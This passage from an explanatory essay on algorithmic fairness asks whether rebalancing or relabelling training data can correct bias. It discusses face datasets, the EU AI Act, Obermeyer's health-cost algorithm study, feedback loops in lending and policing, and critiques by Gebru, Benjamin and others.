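The study is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The researchers recruited mainly through computer science mailing lists, student residences and data science groups, and collected answers between November 2023 and January 2024. Of the 380 people who started the survey, they kept the 85 who finished it and passed their checks. Cancer patients might think differently about a ten-point gap, especially if they belonged to Race B.

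### Who belongs to which group?

Every standard that compares groups depends on how someone assigned people to them. Wang and Deng sorted celebrities into their four categories using recorded nationality and a commercial face-analysis program. Their main source had only about 2,000 usable Indian people and 5,000 Asian people, so they searched Google for more by nationality, then cleaned the results with software and by hand. Nationality is a rough guide to a person's appearance, especially in countries such as South Africa or Brazil.

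People looking at photographs also disagree. The two people who checked a sample of LAION-400M reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.654 with each other for perceived race or ethnicity. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people would agree on 40% of images by chance, a kappa of 0.654 means they agree on about 79% and label roughly one in five differently.

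Errors in recorded group membership can make a dataset look balanced when it isn't. Suppose a dataset records 7,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, but a fifth of those recorded in A belong to B, and a twentieth of those recorded in B belong to A. The true numbers are 5,950 in A and 8,050 in B.

Asking people to describe themselves avoids guessing their identity, and it is the right approach for measuring how well a system works for people who identify with a group. Self-descriptions may be less useful for explaining why a face-recognition system fails, because people who choose the same category can look very different, and the system responds to what is visible. Discrimination may also depend on how other people perceive someone. Developers have to find and ask the participants, which limits the size of the dataset. Sony's FHIBE, which uses self-reported characteristics, has fewer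 than 2,000 people, compared with 28,000 in Balancedface.

Finer categories can reveal gaps that broad ones hide, but each added attribute multiplies the number of groups to fill. The FairFace dataset was meant to be balanced by race, age and gender. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2025) counts its images in all 126 combinations of seven races, nine age ranges and two genders. The largest group, white women in their twenties, has 2,972 training images, while the smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22.

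A dataset can have similar totals for each attribute and still leave out some combinations of attributes. For example, a collection of 50 light-skinned men and 50 dark-skinned women has equal numbers by sex and by skin tone, but no light-skinned women or dark-skinned men.

To equalize the 126 groups by dropping images, a developer would have to cut each group to 22, leaving 2,772 of the 86,744 images. Equalizing them by adding images would take about 288,000 more. Krug and Stober compromised by keeping at most 640 images per group, which reduced the largest group from 135 times the size of the smallest to 29 times.

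Adding six skin types would turn the 126 groups into 756, with an average of 115 images each. Recording whether people wear glasses would double the number of groups. The 22 images of older Middle Eastern women would then be divided among 12 groups.

Developers therefore have to be selective. They could first test which attributes affect the errors, as Sony's team did when it traced a gap in accuracy partly to hairstyle, and then collect data that varies in those attributes. The data would not be balanced on everything, but a limited budget would go towards the differences that affect the classifier's errors.

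### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for data in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 10, training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people the system is meant to be used on, and take account of the place and setting in which it is meant to be used. Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, among other harms, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

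These rules are closest to the idea of matching the population served, and nothing in the article requires equal numbers. A provider could not justify using Globalface for a system in Lisbon just by showing that it matches the world's population. But the word "sufficiently" allows providers to include extra people from small groups, and the duty to look for bias requires them to examine results as well as proportions.

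Checking for bias often requires knowing people's ethnicity, health or other sensitive details, which European data protection law restricts. The 2024 text of Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases, when it was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and when other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. Providers had to protect the data and delete them afterwards. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them and to let more developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2024 wording and dates may therefore no longer describe a provider's current duties.

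Ceccon and colleagues complain that the Act does not define what providers must do to show they have looked hard enough for bias. They propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measurements of under-representation, label bias and proxies that developers can calculate from the dataset itself. The profile would make datasets easier to compare. But as in the college example, the records alone may not show whether a low success rate reflects wrong labels or a real difference, so a provider would still need outside evidence.

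Medical regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain recommended in their 2021 joint principles for machine learning that study participants and datasets represent the intended patient population, with characteristics such as age, sex and race sufficiently represented in a sample of adequate size. The principles are non-binding guidance.

American rules on lending and hiring have focused more on decisions than on data. As Fallah and colleagues explain, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from basing decisions on race or sex, and lawyers commonly read this as ruling out separate models for different groups. A lender then has to use one model for everyone, which is when the mix of training data matters most.

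Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb that Hertweck and colleagues describe as demographic parity with some leeway. If one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of another's, the employer may face a claim of discrimination. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants has a ratio of 0.76, which is below the 0.8 threshold, even if it trained its classifier on equal numbers of men and women.

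## Can changing the data correct bias that begins in institutions?

Changing the data can correct bias when it reaches a classifier through an institution's records, for example through a badly chosen label. But it can't change how hospitals treat patients, where police patrol or whom employers hire. Many critics of the data view think these problems matter more than the makeup of any dataset.

### What the critics argue

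During the PULSE exchange, Gebru recommended to LeCun a tutorial that she and Remi Denton, a colleague at Google, had given that month at a leading computer-vision conference. Only one of its three parts was about data ethics, according to AIhub's *Tutorial on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computer vision* (2020). The others covered who benefits from computer vision and whom it harms, and how researchers could work more responsibly. Gebru's main message, as VentureBeat quoted it, was that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math". She said that fairness was also about society, and that engineers could not avoid that.

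In the lecture *Data, Power, and AI Ethics*, Denton described AI systems as tools that "operate within existing systems of inequality". Denton called "unbiased" data a myth, because data about people come from social processes and reflect society. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin had made a similar point earlier in 2020, telling a machine-learning conference that "computational depth without historic or sociological depth is superficial learning".

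In *Bias in the Machine?* (2026), Gabriela Arriagada-Bruneau criticizes the "isolationist problem", her term for treating bias as a separate fault inside a dataset or model that engineers can find and remove. For example, adding people from an under-represented group to a face collection corrects the numbers but does not address what excluded them. She thinks nobody can eliminate bias in this wide sense, so organizations should keep managing it for as long as they use a system.

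These arguments contain three claims that need separate answers:

- Accurate data can record unjust conditions.
- The choice of task or label can build an injustice into a model.
- A model that is equally accurate for everyone can still harm some groups more than others, depending on where and on whom people use it.

### Accurate records of unjust conditions

In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) give the example of a lender whose applicants include disabled people. If employers discriminate against disabled people, some of these applicants will be unable to repay a loan they could otherwise have afforded.

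Suppose 1,000 disabled and 1,000 non-disabled people apply for loans. Of these, 600 non-disabled applicants would repay, but only 450 disabled applicants would, because employers treat them unfairly. With fair treatment, that number would also be 600. A model that approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay approves 480 non-disabled and 360 disabled applicants. It satisfies equal opportunity, and no test against repayment records will count rejecting the 150 disabled people affected by unfair employment as an error, because they would default.

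Correcting the records can't help here, since they are already right. The lender could decide to accept more defaults, but only government action against the employers would remove the cause.

### A health program that predicted costs

Many American hospitals run programs that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are limited, so hospitals use prediction software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

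The software gives each patient a risk score, and hospitals use thresholds on that score to make decisions. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients in the top 3% for enrollment and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The software's makers chose total medical costs to represent a patient's health needs. The model predicts these costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but does not use race.

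The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The model was fair when judged by its own label, cost. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs the next year, and in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The results for health were very different. At the threshold score for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also tended to have more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

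The reason was that the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of a Black patient's costs therefore underestimated the patient's needs. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including trouble getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors, doctors' perceptions of Black patients and direct discrimination. They did not measure how much each contributed.

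They then trained three new models on the same patients in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model. Black patients made up about 12% of the whole sample.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
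| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the total spending but almost the same share of the avoidable costs that such programs aim to prevent.

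The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers suggested using a new label that combined health with costs, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The new label reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

According to the study's abstract, fixing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation, and none of the retrained models came close to it. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill.

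Doctors made the final decision on most enrollments but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

### Does the health case support the data view?

Changing the mix of patients would not have solved the problem. If the developers had added another million Black patients, the new records would have shown the same low spending, and the model would have learned to predict it more precisely.

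Joint balance might even have made the bias worse. Black patients in the study had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. Making race independent of cost would therefore probably mean giving less weight to Black patients with high costs, and a model trained on the reweighted data would tend to give Black patients lower scores.

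Still, the remedy was to change the data, specifically the labels. "We must change the data we feed the algorithm", Obermeyer and colleagues write, and they say that developers did not need a new fairness technique. This supports LeCun's claim that data are the main source of bias, but not his preferred remedy of equalizing how often each category appears.

The case also supports the critics, because choosing the new label required a decision about what the program was for. Cost is a reasonable label if the aim is to save money, but a hospital may instead want to help the sickest patients, and the developers could not have learned from the cost records which aim to choose. The researchers found the problem because they could also see diagnoses and laboratory results. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed it.

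Benjamin welcomed the study in a commentary, *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), but thought its language too mild. Black patients do not "cost less", she wrote, "so much as they are valued less". If institutions had valued them more, the original model might have worked similarly for everyone. She calls automated systems that deepen racial discrimination while appearing neutral the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws. She wants researchers to build tools that assess how institutions create risk, instead of only rating individuals.

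The spending gap fits Benjamin's explanation, but the study can't separate racism from the effects of poverty. The new label does not close the gap, whatever its cause. It sends more Black patients to one program but doesn't change their ordinary care. It may also miss some of their illnesses, because it counts only chronic conditions that doctors have recorded. CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers* reports that Benjamin later said people can improve such technologies, but that the technologies are not the ultimate solution to structural racism.

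Other fields have the same kind of label problem, often without a better label to use. Denton's lecture describes developers using policing patterns as a proxy for crime, and past hiring and retention as a proxy for the quality of a job candidate. Arriagada-Bruneau points out that COMPAS predicts rearrest, not crime itself.

Suppose 40% of defendants in each of two groups commit another offense, and the police catch three-quarters of the offenders in one group but half in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%, so a model that predicted rearrest perfectly would flag defendants in the more heavily policed group 1.5 times as often. Nobody knows how much of the recorded difference between Black and white defendants arises this way. A hospital can use blood tests to check whether costs reflect patients' health, but a court has no complete record of the crimes that the police missed.

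### Equal accuracy and unequal harm

Even a model with a good label can do more harm to some groups than to others. After the PULSE exchange, Andrew Ng imagined a system that helps payday lenders set interest rates in *How “Unbiased” AI Can Lead to Biased Outcomes*. In California, these lenders can charge an annual rate of 459% on a 14-day loan of $100, or about $17.60 in interest. Because the loans are harmful and Black Americans use them disproportionately, a system that treats every borrower alike would still hurt Black Americans most.

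A system can also make more errors about one group than another when its error rate is the same for both. Suppose a live face-recognition system wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the faces it scans in every group. Police put most of the cameras in neighborhoods where group B lives, so a typical member of B passes a camera 200 times a year, and a typical member of A 20 times. With 100,000 people in each group, the system wrongly flags members of B 2,000 times a year and members of A 200 times. To reduce that difference, the police would have to move the cameras or use them less.

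The same kind of mistake can have worse consequences for one group. In *Race and Gender*, Gebru describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 because of a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Nobody checked the original before the arrest. Gebru argues that the error did so much damage because the authorities watch Palestinians more closely and people trust automated tools too readily.

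Better data might well have prevented that mistake, since translation programs tend to be weaker in languages that developers neglect. But every system makes some errors, and a rule that officers must read the original post before arresting anyone would also guard against those that remain after the data improve.

### When decisions shape the next dataset

Institutions' decisions also affect future data. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it approves them, so it gets no evidence of its mistake when it wrongly refuses someone.

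Suppose 70% of applicants in both group A and group B would repay a loan. A lender has thousands of records from A but has made only 20 loans to people in B. Nine of those borrowers repaid, perhaps because the lender had offered them worse terms. Its model estimates a repayment rate of 70% for A and 45% for B, and the lender approves applicants with an estimate of at least 50%.

Every year, new borrowers from A confirm the estimate of 70%. The lender refuses everyone in B, so it gets no new records from them, and its estimate for B stays at 45%. Balancing the groups would not help, because giving B's 20 records more weight does not change the share that repaid.

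If the lender approved 50 random applicants from B, about 35 would repay and about 15 would default. It would then have 44 repayments from 70 loans, or 63%, which is enough for it to start lending to the group. The lender does need better data here, but it has to change its lending decisions to get them.

Policing can create a similar loop. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime and each patrol records ten offenses a year. One neighborhood has 60 patrols and the other has 40, so the police record 600 and 400 offenses. If they assign each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's records, the split stays at 60 to 40, and the data seem to justify it. If they instead move ten patrols a year to the neighborhood with more recorded crime, the split grows to 70 to 30, then 80 to 20.

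Gebru calls bias that grows a "runaway feedback loop". She cites Kristian Lum and William Isaac's study of Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records of it were concentrated in mostly Black neighborhoods, and a popular prediction program marked those neighborhoods as crime hotspots. Gebru sees the same danger in hiring. If a company is hostile to women, fewer of them will succeed there, and a model trained on its records will learn to recommend men.

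Decisions sometimes change people's lives as well as the records. Arriagada-Bruneau notes that judges may detain more defendants with high COMPAS scores, and that people who are detained can lose their jobs and homes. This raises the measured risk that they will offend later. The next dataset could then be accurate about a risk that the earlier scores helped create.

### The costs of collecting more data

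When a model performs badly for a group because the data include few examples from it, collecting more is the obvious remedy, but much of the burden may fall on the people who supply the data.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) discusses Diversity in Faces, a collection of pictures that IBM released to help make face recognition fairer. IBM took the pictures from Flickr, where photographers had posted them under licenses that allow reuse, but neither the photographers nor the people in them had agreed to the pictures being used in a face-recognition dataset. The paper also cites a deal that gave a company access to face data from Zimbabwe.

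Google also caused a scandal when it collected face scans so that its new phone would recognize a wider range of faces. In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that Google contractors had offered people $5 gift cards for the scans and had particularly sought people with darker skin. Some had approached homeless people in Atlanta, and several workers said that managers had encouraged them to mislead people about the recording. Google suspended the project after the report.

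These cases support Chasalow and Levy's warning about exploitation. Raji and colleagues add that sensitive face data may become available for uses beyond its original purpose.

Ignoring consent can also make a dataset less useful for fairness research. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out that images collected from the web without consent often lack the information about people that researchers need to test for bias. Researchers can record this information by asking people directly, as Sony did for FHIBE. Collecting images without consent has also led to retractions.

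Some critics object more fundamentally that being included in a harmful system is no benefit. Gebru applies this objection to programs that classify faces as male or female. These programs treat gender as fixed and visible, and they can misgender transgender people or expose them in public, however accurate they become on average. Equal accuracy for darker-skinned women would not answer that objection. In *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, Gebru and Denton (2024) conclude that fairness methods address only a narrow part of the harm that computer vision can do, and that researchers should keep the option of not building a system.

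The objection is persuasive for only some systems. A patient whose skin cancer a classifier misses would clearly gain from better data about people like her. Police face recognition is a harder case. Greater accuracy helps a person whom the system would otherwise have misidentified, even if she thinks the police should not use it at all. But a more accurate system is easier to defend, so the police may use it more and watch her group more closely.

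### The case for working on data anyway

A defender of the data view can accept most of this and still argue that data are the best place to begin. People can inspect a dataset, change it and test the result within months. Making American health care treat Black and white patients equally could take decades, and patients who need extra help now would gain nothing from waiting. The 84% reduction in the manufacturer's test required no change in what hospitals spent. Datasets also give regulators something specific to examine, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to examine theirs.

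Measuring a gap can also lead to action outside the dataset. According to Gebru, American politicians called for rules on police use of facial analysis after *Gender Shades*. In June 2020, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM said they would stop selling face recognition to the police, at least for a time. VentureBeat credits the study with a major role in those decisions, but the companies made them during worldwide protests against racism and police violence, so it is hard to know how much the study contributed.

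But companies may fix only what outsiders measure. In October 2019, Raji and colleagues tested three companies' programs on pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 in each of four groups defined by sex and skin tone. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups.

| Company | Male or female | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
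| Clarifai | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Earlier public tests had examined how Microsoft's and Amazon's programs classified sex, and the gaps on that task had almost disappeared. Nobody had publicly tested Clarifai's program on sex, or Microsoft's and Amazon's on age. The figures are imprecise because each group had only 20 people, but the difference between a gap of 0.25 points and one of 19.1 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

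A good test result can also give a system more approval than it deserves. When Raji and colleagues wrote, several proposed laws would have made such tests a condition for accrediting face recognition or lifting a ban on it. They advised against this because an accuracy test does not cover how a company obtained its data or how its customers will use the product. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* cites a similar warning that debiasing datasets and models can distract from more serious harms.

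Arriagada-Bruneau cites the argument that a biased model can reveal an overlooked injustice, and that correcting the model too soon may hide it. In the health case, researchers studied the biased model and learned how much less the health system spent on equally ill Black patients. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing the original gap along with the correction.

### Where the two sides agree

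The two sides are closer than the argument on Twitter suggested. LeCun included the way people deploy a system among the causes of bias. Arriagada-Bruneau calls reweighting and similar techniques "valuable tools" and says she is not asking developers to solve structural injustice. Gebru and Denton discuss changes to data that can reduce some harms, such as removing hate speech from image captions so that a model does not learn to repeat it.

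People who hold either position can ask what a label measures, how people produced the records, and what happens after a system goes into use. They disagree mainly about whether good data are enough to justify using a classifier. Kusner and Loftus suggest that an algorithm may be the wrong solution when ethnicity or another group attribute influences nearly every piece of information in the data, or when earlier attempts to reduce the bias failed because people changed their behavior in response. They argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing would not address many of the ethical problems of criminal justice.

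Arriagada-Bruneau would give the decision to a review body that includes people from outside the engineering team and has the power to suspend a system. The body would keep checking how judges or doctors use the scores and whether the people affected can challenge them. She explains what this would involve for COMPAS but offers no evidence that organizations with such bodies do less harm. The label change in the health case is a much narrower remedy, but its effect has been measured.
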